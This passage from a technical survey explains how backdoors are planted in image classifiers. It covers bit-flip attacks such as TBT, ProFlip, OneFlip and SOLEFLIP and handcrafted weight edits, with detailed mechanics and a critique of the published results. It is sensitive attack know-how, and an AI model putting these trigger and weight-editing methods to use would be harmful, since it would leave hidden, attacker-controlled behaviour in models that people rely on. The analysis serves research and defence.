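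### Where "28 to 34 times fewer" comes from

Chen and colleagues say that ProFlip needs 28 to 34 times fewer flips than TBT, although TBT's 84 flips are only 7 times ProFlip's 12. They compared the 12 flips with 413, another TBT result for the same dataset, architecture, target class and trigger size. They write that they picked the TBT result with about the same clean accuracy and success rate as their own.

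Rakin and colleagues had run TBT with different numbers of weights:

| Attack | Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 10 | 37 | 79.70% | 79.54% |
| TBT | 24 | 84 | 91.93% | 82.28% |
| TBT | 48 | 173 | 89.45% | 81.80% |
| TBT | 97 | 413 | 93.23% | 89.09% |
| TBT | 145 | 623 | 93.41% | 89.38% |
| TBT | 188 | 803 | 95.62% | 89.23% |
| ProFlip | 2 | 12 | 97.9% | 90.3% |

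Going from 84 flips to 413 raises the success rate by only 1.3 percentage points but clean accuracy by 6.8. So the choice between TBT's two well-known counts depends mostly on how much clean accuracy the attacker wants to keep.

The effect of the success rate on the flip count is clearer further down the table, where nearly doubling the flips from 413 to 803 raises success by 2.4 points and hardly changes clean accuracy. For the same attack on the same network, TBT's reported count could be 37 flips if 79% success is enough, but would have to be 803 if 95% is required.

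ProFlip's flip count also depends on the required success rate, but less steeply. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report 15 flips when the search stops at 94% success. When they raised the threshold to 97% for the comparison with TBT, the count rose to 19. TBT had reached 99.9% success on ImageNet with 568 flips.

Using 413 is fairer than using 84 and, if anything, still favors TBT, since no TBT row in the table matches ProFlip on either measure. However, the two attacks started from different networks. Each lowered its own network's clean accuracy by about 2.8 points, more than the one point that the background section gave as an example of an acceptable loss.

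It is less clear that ProFlip's advantage comes from choosing better bits. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, TBT flipped 565 bits of a VGG-16 network and reached a success rate of only 73.8%, while ProFlip reached 94.5% with 20 flips. Chen and colleagues attribute TBT's failure to attacking the wrong layer, and they show that their own attack works better in the layer they chose. But their trigger alone, with no bits flipped, succeeded on 83.46% of images, which is already more than TBT's trigger and bit flips achieved together.

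### Limiting the number of flips directly

Two attacks from 2022, both with Jiawang Bai as first author, include the number of flips in the optimisation problem. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the triggered samples attack. It treats every bit of the classification layer and the pixels of a square patch as unknowns, and minimises the usual two losses while allowing at most $k$ flips.

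Gradient descent can't work directly with unknowns that have to be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues get around this by letting each of the $V$ bits be a real number $b_i$ that must satisfy two conditions:

$$0 \le b_i \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{V}\big(b_i - \tfrac12\big)^2 = \tfrac{V}{4}$$

A number between 0 and 1 is at most ½ away from ½, so the sum can reach $V/4$ only if every $b_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The limit on flips also becomes a smooth condition, because for zeros and ones the number of differing bits equals the squared distance between the old and new values. The numbers can break these conditions at first, but the solver raises the penalty for doing so as it runs. It is not guaranteed to converge, but it did in the paper's experiments.

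On ImageNet, with an 8-bit ResNet-18, the attack needed an average of 3.4 flips for 95.63% success, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller ResNet-20, it needed 4.5 flips for 96.06% success, but clean accuracy fell by about four points.

The number of flips depended heavily on the network. VGG-16 on ImageNet took 164.6 flips, which Bai and colleagues attribute to its much wider layers. A ResNet-18 trained with a penalty on weights close to zero took 63.6, and clean accuracy fell by almost seven points.

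They also varied the size of the patch on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over all ten target classes. The unattacked network had a clean accuracy of 92.16%.

| Patch | Share of the image | Bits flipped | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3.5% | 14.9 | 95.02% | 51.84% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 9.6 | 95.18% | 75.40% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.8% | 4.3 | 95.67% | 88.82% |
| 12 × 12 | 14.1% | 1.5 | 98.61% | 91.43% |
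| 14 × 14 | 19.1% | 0.4 | 99.82% | 92.00% |
| 16 × 16 | 25.0% | 0.1 | 99.99% | 92.15% |

For the two largest patches, the published averages and standard deviations are possible only if nine of the ten target classes needed no flips. In those nine cases, the patch fools the unmodified classifier, so there is no backdoor in the network. With the smallest patch, the attack depends much more on the flips, and they wreck the network's performance on ordinary images.

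ProFlip shows a similar trend. Chen and colleagues needed three flips when the patch covered 11.82% of the image. When it covered 6.25%, they needed 42 and still only reached 91.13% success.

Hardly Perceptible Trojan, the other 2022 attack, uses the same kind of solver but alters the whole image instead of adding a patch. It shifts each colour value by up to 4% of the full range and moves pixels slightly out of place. Fifteen people rated the altered images from 1 (obvious) to 5 (hard to notice), and the average was 4.0, compared with 1.0 for TBT's square. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues needed 10 flips for 95.2% success, and clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.6%. On CIFAR-10, 12 flips gave 94.1% success, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

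ProFlip also reports a control that optimises the trigger with no flips allowed, which shows how much the flips contribute. On CIFAR-10 the trigger alone succeeded on 90.9% of images, so the 12 flips added about three points. The flips mattered more on ImageNet, where the trigger alone reached 70.5%. Adding flips to that finished trigger raised success to 89.2%, and optimising the trigger and flips together raised it to 95.2%.

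The few bit flips this attack allows can't compensate for a very weak trigger. When Bai and colleagues limited the colour shift to 1% on CIFAR-10, the solver flipped two bits and the attack success rate was 10.4%, about the same as for a network that didn't respond to the trigger.

### Why most of these attacks change the classification layer

TBT and both of the 2022 attacks change only the classification layer, and ProFlip ends up changing that layer in ResNet-18. One reason is that the effect of a change there is easy to contain. Raising a weight from a neuron to the target logit leaves every other logit unchanged. As with TrojanNN, it also has little effect on clean images if the neuron's activation is low on them. A change in an early layer passes through every later layer, and the network applies a changed convolutional filter at every position in the image.

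The search is also easier in this layer. Changing classification weights doesn't change the feature activations, so the attacker can finish the trigger first and then look for bits without rerunning the whole network for every candidate. With the activations fixed, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of these weights, so gradient descent on them has no bad local minima, although rounding to integers and limiting the number of flips remove that guarantee. The layer is also small, with 5,120 of the about 11 million weights in a ten-class ResNet-18.

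ProFlip scores parameters across the whole network, and for ResNet-18 it picked the classification weights on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is some evidence that the classification layer is a good target and not just a convenient one. Chen and colleagues then tested a defence that keeps those weights out of memory in their raw form, by storing them as factors that the computer multiplies together. This forced the search into other layers, where it reached only 73.7% success on CIFAR-10 with 111 bit flips in 30 parameters, and 67.1% on ImageNet with 127 flips. The search is greedy and could have missed better choices, but the gap between these results and those of the undefended attack is large.

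VGG-16 is an exception, because the scoring picked the biases of its second-to-last convolutional layer. A bias is a single stored number, but the network adds it at every position of a channel, on clean and triggered images alike. On CIFAR-10, changing three biases with 16 flips gave the attack a 94.8% success rate and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Protecting these biases did less to stop the attack than protecting the classification weights did in ResNet-18. The attack still succeeded 90.4% of the time, although it needed 128 flips.

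Rakin and colleagues also tried TBT on Network in Network, whose last layer, unusually, is convolutional and which averages each output channel to get the score for a class. The attack still had a 99% success rate, but clean accuracy fell to 77%. They suspect that the averaging caused the drop. The convolution may also contribute, because a changed weight acts at every position of the feature map, which gives clean images many more chances to activate the Trojan.

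## OneFlip and SOLEFLIP: a backdoor from a single flipped bit

OneFlip, an attack by Li and colleagues, reduces the number of bit flips to one by choosing the weight before the trigger. It first finds a weight in the classification layer that a single flip would make unusually large, then computes a trigger that excites the feature neuron connected to that weight. TBT and ProFlip instead choose some feature neurons and a trigger first, then look for bits whose flips make the trigger work.

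Choosing the bit before the trigger matters because a single flip leaves few options. A trigger chosen first would activate only some neurons, and there may be no single bit flip in those neurons' weights that is strong enough to create the backdoor. The trigger is much easier to adapt, since even a 32 × 32 image has thousands of colour values that can be changed.

Before building the attack, Li and colleagues checked that one weight could carry a backdoor. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and overwrote its 5,120 classification weights one at a time with values from 1 to 40. Without using a trigger, they set the activation feeding the changed weight to 2 and counted how many test images the network then assigned to the class that weight connects to. With values from 1 to 30, many of the weights gave a high success rate and barely reduced clean accuracy, but noticeably fewer did at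 40.

### Filling in the missing exponent bit

The flip changes a weight, the trigger changes the neuron's activation, and the product of the two is added to the target class's logit. Li and colleagues consider two ways to make this product 15: a weight of 10 with an activation of 1.5, or a weight of 1.5 with an activation of 10. In theory, the large weight seems better because it affects only the target class, whereas a large activation feeds into every class and probably needs a more visible trigger.

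But one flip can't turn an ordinary weight into 10. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so in the 32-bit format described in the background section, the top bit of their exponent is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$ and ruins the network. Flipping any of the seven lower exponent bits leaves the exponent field at 01111111 (127) or less, which keeps the weight below 2. A mantissa flip enlarges a weight by at most half, and a sign flip doesn't change its magnitude.

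So OneFlip uses a moderately large weight and a strong activation. It looks for positive weights whose exponent is one bit short of 01111111, meaning that the top bit is 0 and exactly one of the other seven bits is 0. Li and colleagues call these weights eligible. Setting the missing bit to 1 makes the exponent field 127, and the weight becomes

$$v = 2^{127-127}\times(1+\text{mantissa}) = 1+\text{mantissa}$$

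The mantissa is at least 0 and less than 1, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2 however small the old one was:

| Weight before the flip | Exponent field before | The flip multiplies the weight by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 01111110 | 2 | 0.75 → 1.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 01111101 | 4 | 0.375 → 1.5 |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 01111011 | 16 | 0.107 → 1.707 |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 01110111 | 256 | 0.005 → 1.28 |

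Three more exponent patterns qualify, but only for weights below about 0.00003. A weight of 0.2 falls in a gap between the ranges. Its exponent field, 01111100, ends in two zeros, and the best single flip raises the weight to 0.8. That might still be enough for a backdoor with a stronger trigger, so the rule probably misses some usable weights.

The third example in the table comes from a real model, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 that Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) released as a sample with their code and describe in *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix*. They flipped one bit in the weight from feature neuron 58 to class 6, raising it from 0.107 to 1.707. Clean accuracy fell from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the attack succeeded on every test image.

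Eligible weights are common. In the CIFAR-10 network, 789 of the 5,120 classification weights (15%) qualify, with at least 69 for every class. In an ImageNet network, 57,574 of 768,000 qualify, with at least 30 for each of the 1,000 classes. An attacker can therefore target any class and still have a choice of bits to flip, which helps because only some memory cells can be flipped.

These bits are a very small share of the whole network, though. A ten-class ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights of 32 bits each, so even if all 789 eligible weights worked, that would be about one bit in 450,000. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) put the share of bits that matter to bit-flip attacks in general at less than 0.01%, and they cite earlier work in which random flips in the weights had a negligible effect on predictions. A random fault is therefore very unlikely to create a backdoor, and an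 attacker has to know exactly which bit to flip.

### When the target class wins

Raising the weight and exciting the neuron doesn't guarantee that the target class gets the highest logit. The condition for that follows from the logit formula in the background section. Let $k$ be the feature neuron that the trigger excites, $a_k$ its activation on a triggered image, and $t$ the target class. Separate neuron $k$'s contribution to the logit of any class $c$ from everything else:

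$$z_c = w_{c,k}\,a_k + r_c, \qquad r_c = b_c + \sum_{j\neq k} w_{c,j}\,a_j$$

The flip changes $w_{t,k}$ to a larger value $w'_{t,k}$ and leaves every other weight alone. The target class then beats a rival $c$ if $w'_{t,k}\,a_k + r_t > w_{c,k}\,a_k + r_c$. Rearranged, this is

$$a_k\,\big(w'_{t,k} - w_{c,k}\big) > r_c - r_t$$

The left-hand side is the activation times the gap between the flipped weight and the rival's weight from the same neuron. The right-hand side is the rival's lead from the biases and all the other neurons. The inequality has to hold for every rival.

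In Li and colleagues' illustration, the trigger raises the neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, and the flip raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5. Suppose the strongest rival class has a weight of 0.2 from this neuron and leads the target class by 9 before this neuron's contribution is counted. Without the flip, the neuron gives the target class an advantage of 10 × (0.75 − 0.2) = 5.5, and the rival wins. With the flip, the advantage is 10 × (1.5 − 0.2) = 13, and the target class wins by 4. On a clean image, where the activation is 0.1, the flip adds only 0.1 × (1.5 − 0.75) = 0.075 to the target logit, so the prediction changes only if the target class was already within 0.075 of winning.

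The flip changes the outcome only when the rival's lead is between 5.5 and 13. If the lead were 5 instead of 9, the trigger would work without any flip, and if it were 14, the attack would fail even with the flip.

The attack can work without the flip when the target class already has the largest weight from the chosen neuron, because a high enough activation will then overcome any fixed lead. In the example, overcoming a lead of 9 takes an activation above 16.4 without the flip and above 6.9 with it. Barring ties, every feature neuron has one class with the largest weight, but the attacker may want a different class or may not be able to excite the neuron enough.

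When the weight starts small, the attack on the chosen class does depend on the flipped bit. Before the flip, the weight of 0.107 is below the rival's 0.2, so exciting the neuron raises the rival's score more than the chosen class's, and no activation can overcome the rival's lead of 9. After the flip to 1.707, an activation of about 6 is enough.

### Fitting the trigger to the neuron

OneFlip's trigger consists of a pattern of colours $\tau$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The triggered image is

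$$x' = (1-m)\circ x + m\circ\tau$$

Gradient descent adjusts the pattern and the mask together, on the attacker's clean images, to minimise

$$-\sum_x \log \frac{e^{a_k(x')}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x')}} \;+\; \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The fraction compares the chosen neuron with the whole feature layer, so the first term falls when neuron $k$ becomes more active or when other feature neurons become less active. TrojanNN's objective, by contrast, only pushes the chosen neurons towards a set value. Lower activity in the other neurons may also reduce the rival's existing lead, so OneFlip's trigger can help on both sides of the inequality.

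The second term adds up the mask's values and keeps the trigger faint. A larger $\lambda$ gives a fainter trigger, but it also makes the neuron less active and leaves fewer working combinations of weight and trigger. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001. They used 1,024 clean images in the main experiments, but raising the number from 32 to 4,096 on CIFAR-10 increased the neuron's output only slightly.

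The activation of 10 in the illustration is much higher than the attack usually reached. In tests on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\lambda$, the chosen neurons' average output was about 1.5 at most. Multiplied by a weight below 2, that adds less than 3 to the target logit. For this to change the prediction, other classes' leads over the target on triggered images must be fairly small. The trigger may help shrink those leads by lowering other neurons' activations or covering part of the object.

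The objective doesn't include the target class, so all the weights leading out of one neuron can share a trigger, and the bit the attacker flips decides which class the trigger leads to. OneFlip therefore computes one trigger per neuron instead of one per weight, which saves time. The full search took about 24 minutes on CIFAR-10 and three days on ImageNet. TBT took four hours on the same CIFAR-10 model.

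### Results on four datasets

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and ImageNet. They used convolutional networks for the first three datasets and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, for ImageNet. They repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results over all target classes. For comparison, they adapted TBT to the same full-precision models.

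| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | OneFlip: accuracy lost (points) | OneFlip: success | TBT: accuracy lost (points) | TBT: success | TBT: bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 1.26 | 96.86% | 2,051 |
| GTSRB | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.79 | 95.43% | 2,116 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 4.20 | 96.91% | 2,088 |
| ImageNet | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 2.42 | 98.41% | 2,072 |

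OneFlip comfortably met both requirements for a backdoor, with a mean success rate of 99.6% and an average drop in clean accuracy of 0.06 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 network is weak for a ResNet-18, but the attack also succeeded 99.93% of the time on a version of ResNet-18 designed for small images, which had 94.46% clean accuracy.

These averages cover only combinations of weight and trigger that had already passed OneFlip's checks. OneFlip first flips each eligible bit and measures accuracy on the 1,024 clean images. It keeps the weight if accuracy drops by no more than 0.1%, which allows one extra mistake. It then adds the trigger and keeps the combination only if the model assigns all 1,024 images to the target class. The 99.6% success rate therefore doesn't measure how often a randomly chosen eligible weight would work. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 789 weights on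 CIFAR-10 passed both checks. The filtered rate is the relevant one for an attacker who can test everything in advance on a copy of the model.

The attacker's images also overlap with the test images. According to the artifact appendix, the attacker's CIFAR-10 sample is the first batch of the test set, and Li and colleagues measured success on all 10,000 test images. The overlap makes almost no difference, because a success rate of 99.96% means about four failures. Even if all four were among the 8,976 images outside that batch, success on those images would still exceed 99.95%.

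The comparison with TBT's 2,000 flips exaggerates OneFlip's advantage. TBT doesn't try to minimize flips, and many of those it makes in a 32-bit weight are probably in low mantissa bits that barely change the weight's value. A better comparison from the same experiments is DeepVenom, which was designed for full-precision models and flips bits while the victim is fine-tuning the network. It needed between 21 and 39 flips on average, depending on the dataset, and succeeded about 97% of the time, so OneFlip's single flip is still a large improvement.

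### After retraining

A victim might occasionally retrain the model, which changes the weights the attacker planned around. Li and colleagues simulated this with five more passes over the training data at a low learning rate. Their attacker kept the old triggers and didn't know the new weights, so the attacker tried the planned bit and each of the other six lower exponent bits of the same weight.

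On CIFAR-10, mean success fell to 13.3% after the first pass and stayed there, but the best combination still succeeded on 99.9% of images. The other datasets followed the same pattern, with mean success between 1.4% and 5.3% and the best combination succeeding on about 99% of images or more.

The triggers' effect changed little during retraining. On CIFAR-10, the excited neurons' average output shifted by at most 0.003. The low mean is therefore puzzling, because an eligible weight stays eligible unless it crosses a power of two, and gentle retraining shouldn't push many weights that far. Counting flips of the wrong bits could explain only part of the drop. In an eligible weight, six of the seven lower exponent bits are already 1, and flipping any of them shrinks the weight. Counting those six failures for every success would give a mean of about 25% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on CIFAR-100, where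 the reported mean is 1.4%. The average may also include combinations that didn't work before retraining, but the paper's description is too brief to tell.

The best case shows that each retrained network still had a one-bit backdoor, but not that an attacker would find it quickly without seeing the new weights. An attacker who had to try combinations on the running model could fail many times. One who obtained the retrained weights could repeat the search, and there would probably be about as many eligible weights as before, since eligibility depends only on a weight's size.

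### SOLEFLIP: one flip in an integer weight

OneFlip's exponent trick doesn't work on a quantized model, whose weights are small integers without an exponent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, by three of OneFlip's five authors, presents SOLEFLIP, an attack for quantized models. Like OneFlip, SOLEFLIP finds a promising weight, fits a trigger to it, and then flips one bit of the weight. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, it succeeded on an average of 98.9% of triggered images, and the average loss of clean accuracy rounded to 0.0%.

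Researchers had regarded quantization as some protection against random bit flips because, as Abumandour and colleagues explain, lower precision limits how far one flip can move a weight. But a backdoor doesn't need an extreme weight. OneFlip avoids the exponent bit that would produce one and compensates for the smaller weight with a strong activation.

SOLEFLIP changes a 0 bit to a 1, according to the supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*. In the usual 8-bit encoding, setting the second-highest bit gives the largest possible increase, 64 steps. Setting the top bit lowers the weight by 128 steps, which does not help the target class if the neuron's activation is positive. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 is stored as 50, or 00110010. Setting the second-highest bit gives 01110010, or 114, and the weight becomes 1.14.

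The winning condition is the same as for OneFlip. With the same activation of 10 and the same rival, which has a weight of 0.2 and a lead of 9, the neuron gives the target class an advantage of 10 × (0.50 − 0.2) = 3 before the flip. After the flip, the advantage is 10 × (1.14 − 0.2) = 9.4, so the target class narrowly wins.

Under the scaling that Rakin and colleagues use, an integer flip can make a weight match the layer's largest, which is 127 steps in size, but not exceed it. OneFlip's flipped weight, by contrast, lands between 1 and 2 even if the others are around 0.05. In an integer model, the attacker should therefore favour a neuron whose weights to the rival classes are small or negative, so that the flipped weight is still much larger than they are.

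Making the weights smaller doesn't help the defender much. Halving every weight in the layer halves the step and therefore the gap, but it also roughly halves the rival's lead, which is mostly a sum of weights times activations, so the same activation is still enough. Coarser storage doesn't help much either. In a 4-bit integer, the largest weight is 7 steps and setting one bit can add at most 4, or 57% of that weight. In an 8-bit integer, the largest weight is 127 steps and setting one bit can add at most 64, or 50%.

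### How much of the work the trigger does

To separate the trigger's effect from the flip's, Li and colleagues tested OneFlip with only the trigger and with only the flipped bit. They also tested an attack that changes no bits. For this attack, they used the same 1,024 images to compute a universal perturbation, a single pattern optimised to make the unmodified network assign any image to the target class.

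| Dataset | OneFlip's trigger, no flip | Flip, no trigger | Trigger and flip | Universal perturbation, no flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 99.96% | 44.2% |
| GTSRB | 4.6% | 3.3% | 99.35% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 99.93% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.33% | 56.3% |

The flip alone has almost no effect, since its 10.2% on CIFAR-10 is about chance. The trigger alone has only slightly more effect. If the images that really belong to the target class were still assigned to it, the trigger moved about 5% of the other images into that class.

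(The results for the trigger alone and the flip alone are averages over every weight that passed the accuracy check. The results for both together are identical to the main ones, which cover only combinations that also passed the success check. Either nearly every weight passes, or the columns average over different sets. The gap is far too large for this to explain much of it.)

Even before the flip, the trigger may already push many images into a wrong class. The 14.3% success rate would not show this, because it counts only images classified as the target class. OneFlip optimises the trigger to excite a neuron, without regard to the target class. By the winning condition, an excited neuron favours whichever class has the largest weight from it, and before the flip that is often not the target. Li and colleagues don't report which classes the other images are assigned to.

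The universal perturbation is a better test of what an attacker can achieve without changing any bits, because it is designed to produce the target class. It succeeded on 28% to 56% of images, so by this comparison the single flip adds 43 to 71 percentage points to the success rate. The standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 14 points, which suggests that some target classes were much easier to reach than others.

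Even this figure depends on how much of the image the attacker may alter. Li and colleagues don't state a size limit for the perturbation or compare its visibility with that of OneFlip's trigger. Bai and colleagues' experiments showed that a strong enough trigger needs few flips or none, so a single flip is most useful when the trigger has to be faint or small.

The supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* gives some indirect evidence on the same question by applying Neural Cleanse, the detection method of Wang and colleagues, to models with a SOLEFLIP backdoor. The method computes a trigger for every class and looks for one that is unusually small, since a backdoor normally creates a shortcut to the target class. The triggers computed for the target class looked much like those for other classes. This fits the idea that one flip doesn't make the target class much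 easier to reach unless the attacker knows which neuron to excite. But the evidence is limited to pictures for one target class per dataset, and the method's search could have missed the shortcut.

The network multiplies the weight by the activation, so neither can sensibly be assigned a percentage of the attack's effect. But the attacker's effort goes overwhelmingly into the trigger. For a 32 × 32 colour image, OneFlip flips one bit but tunes 3,072 colour values and 1,024 mask values. For the ImageNet model, it tunes about 200,000 values in total.

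## Handcrafted backdoors: setting the weights by calculation

OneFlip and SOLEFLIP flip only one bit because each flip in memory is difficult. Hong and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the model file and so doesn't face this limit. Their attack edits 3–10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer to make the backdoor harder to notice and remove.

An attacker measures how neurons respond to the trigger and calculates new weights and biases from those measurements, instead of training the network. The method needs 50 to 250 sample images. On a laptop, it takes a few minutes for a small network and about an hour for a large one.

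### From the trigger to the target class

The attack uses single neurons as logic gates. A neuron with two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, acts as an "and" gate if its bias is $-\max(w_1,w_2)$. One active input can at most cancel this bias, so the neuron fires only when both are active. With a bias just above $-\min(w_1,w_2)$, either input is enough and the neuron acts as an "or" gate. A neuron with one such input, a negative weight $w$ and a bias of $-w$ acts as a "not" gate. Combinations of these gates can express any yes-or-no rule, so in principle an attacker could wire any trigger condition into an untrained network.

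In a trained network, activations aren't just 0 or 1, and many neurons already help classify ordinary images. The attacker therefore looks for spare neurons by silencing each one in turn and rerunning about 100 sample images. A neuron is a candidate if silencing it doesn't lower accuracy. This test is fairly coarse, since a single extra mistake in 100 images lowers accuracy by a percentage point. Neurons that are harmless to silence one at a time may also matter when the attacker repurposes dozens of them.

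Next, the attacker measures how well each candidate distinguishes triggered images from clean ones. Hong and colleagues fit one normal curve to the neuron's activations on clean images, $p(a)$, and another to its activations on triggered images, $p'(a)$. The separation is one minus the area that the two curves share:

$$s = 1 - \int \min\big(p(a),\,p'(a)\big)\,da$$

A neuron's separation is 0 if it responds to both kinds of image in the same way and 1 if its response curves for the two kinds don't overlap. In each layer, the attacker picks the candidate neurons with the highest separation.

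The curves usually overlap a lot at first, so the attacker widens the gap by scaling up the weights that connect the chosen neurons in one layer to the chosen neurons in the next. If a neuron is more active on clean images, the attacker flips the sign of its outgoing weight so that the trigger still raises the next neuron's activation. If scaling isn't enough, the attacker also shrinks the weights from the other neurons, which add noise. The goal is a separation of at least 0.99, which for two curves of equal width puts the averages about 5.2 standard deviations apart.

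The attacker then sets the bias so that clean images leave the neuron silent. If the neuron's input on clean images has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new bias is

$$b = -\mu - k\sigma$$

with $k$ between about 1 and 3. Hong and colleagues call this the guard bias. If the inputs really follow a normal curve, about 16% of clean images still activate the neuron at $k=1$, 2.3% at $k=2$ and 0.1% at $k=3$. A larger $k$ also removes more of the triggered signal, which is why the wide separation has to come first.

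Finally, the attacker increases the weights that connect the chosen neurons in the last hidden layer to the target class's logit. Because these neurons are mostly inactive on clean images, the larger weights have little effect unless the trigger is present. The attacker can change the target class by redoing only this step.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose neurons A1 and A2 each average 1 on clean images and 2 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each case. Both feed neuron B in the next layer with a weight of 0.1. B's other inputs add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and B's bias is zero. The largest weight in the layer is 0.8, and the attacker doesn't want to exceed it.

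| Step | B's input, clean | B's input, triggered | Standard deviation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Raise both weights to 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Cut B's other incoming weights to a quarter | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Set the guard bias to −2.2 ($k=2$) | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

A typical clean image now gives B a negative input, so its output is zero, while a typical triggered image gives an output of 1.0. B therefore acts roughly like an "and" gate, with a large output only when both A1 and A2 rise. If A1 rises to 2 but A2 stays at 1, B's output is 0.8 × 3 − 2.2 = 0.2.

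Suppose the strongest rival class leads the target class by 6 on triggered images and gets nothing from B. B alone would need an outgoing weight above 6 to overcome this lead. A defender would easily spot such a weight if the largest other weight in the classification layer is also 0.8. Ten neurons like B, each with a weight of 0.8 to the target logit, add 10 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 8, so the target class wins by 2 without any unusually large weight. The backdoor would still work if a defender removed any two of the ten neurons, because the other eight add 6.4.

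### Convolutional filters and the choice of trigger

An attacker who edits only the fully connected layers has little to amplify if the trigger barely changes the output of the convolutional layers before them. Hong and colleagues describe two ways to address this.

For a small network, "Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks" describes an attack that edits filters. A filter responds most strongly to an image patch that matches its weights, so the attacker copies the trigger pattern into the filter. To find filters the network can do without, the attacker first disables each channel in turn. The paper reports that disabling any one of about 90% of the filters lowers accuracy by at most five points. The attacker then overwrites one to three filters in the first layer, replacing only the weights for one input channel, such as red. In later layers, the attacker copies the average difference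 between the channels on clean and triggered images.

Complicated trigger patterns work better than plain ones. Hong and colleagues found it much easier to separate clean images from images with a checkerboard than from images with a square of one colour, presumably because ordinary images contain many plain patches and few checkerboards.

For deeper networks, they leave the filters unchanged and adapt the trigger instead, much as TrojanNN does. Starting from an ordinary pattern, they take 50 small gradient steps that increase the difference between triggered and clean activations at a chosen layer. They then edit the fully connected layers as before. They call this a meet-in-the-middle attack because the trigger produces the difference in activations at the chosen layer, and the edited weights use that difference to change the classification.

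### How much they edit and how well it works

If the attacker chooses 3–10% of the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers, the connections between the chosen neurons make up only 0.09–1% of the connections between those layers. With 512 neurons in each layer, that is 15 to 51 neurons per layer and 225 to about 2,600 weights. If the attacker also has to shrink the chosen neurons' other incoming weights, the share of weights changed can rise to 3–10%. By comparison, TBT changed 24 weights in its best-known result, ProFlip changed two and OneFlip changed one.

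These percentages worked, but Hong and colleagues had no reason to look for the minimum. The percentages are therefore only a loose upper bound on how many neurons a backdoor needs, and later attackers succeeded with one unit in each layer.

Hong and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and PubFigs (photographs of 65 public figures). They used a fully connected network, small convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and Inception-ResNet, a much deeper convolutional network. The triggers were 4 × 4 squares in the lower right corner (plain, checkerboard or random) and a larger watermark. In the table, ranges cover the different triggers, and a dash marks a combination missing from the main results.

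| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning | Success after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97% | 94–95% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 81% | 80–81% | 96–100% | 95–100% | – |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 89% | 86–88% | 99–100% | 97–98% | 89–96% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 96–100% | 88–95% | 81–90% |
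| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 92% | 100% | – | – |
| Inception-ResNet, PubFigs | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% | – |

The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every case and lowered clean accuracy by at most three percentage points. On MNIST, that drop doubled the error rate from 3% to 6%, which a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice.

The triggers are impressively small. A 4 × 4 square covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas Bai and colleagues' bit-flip attack ruined clean accuracy even with a patch about twice that size. The two attacks used different networks, but the contrast suggests that an attacker who can edit more than the classification layer can use a smaller trigger.

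The plain square didn't work on the convolutional SVHN network. Patterns in the corners of photographs had little effect on Inception-ResNet, whose training images had no faces there. Hong and colleagues used only the watermark for that network.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The guard bias is meant to protect the backdoor against fine-tuning, in which the victim continues training the model on clean data. The protection comes from the way gradients pass through a silent neuron. Let $u$ be a weight into the neuron, $x$ the activation it multiplies, $z$ the neuron's total input and $h$ its output. Then

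$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot x$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. If clean images leave the neuron silent, they produce no gradient for its incoming weights. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient is proportional to $h$, which is zero. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore leaves the edited weights around the neuron almost untouched, unless the training method also shrinks all weights by a fixed fraction at each step, as many do.

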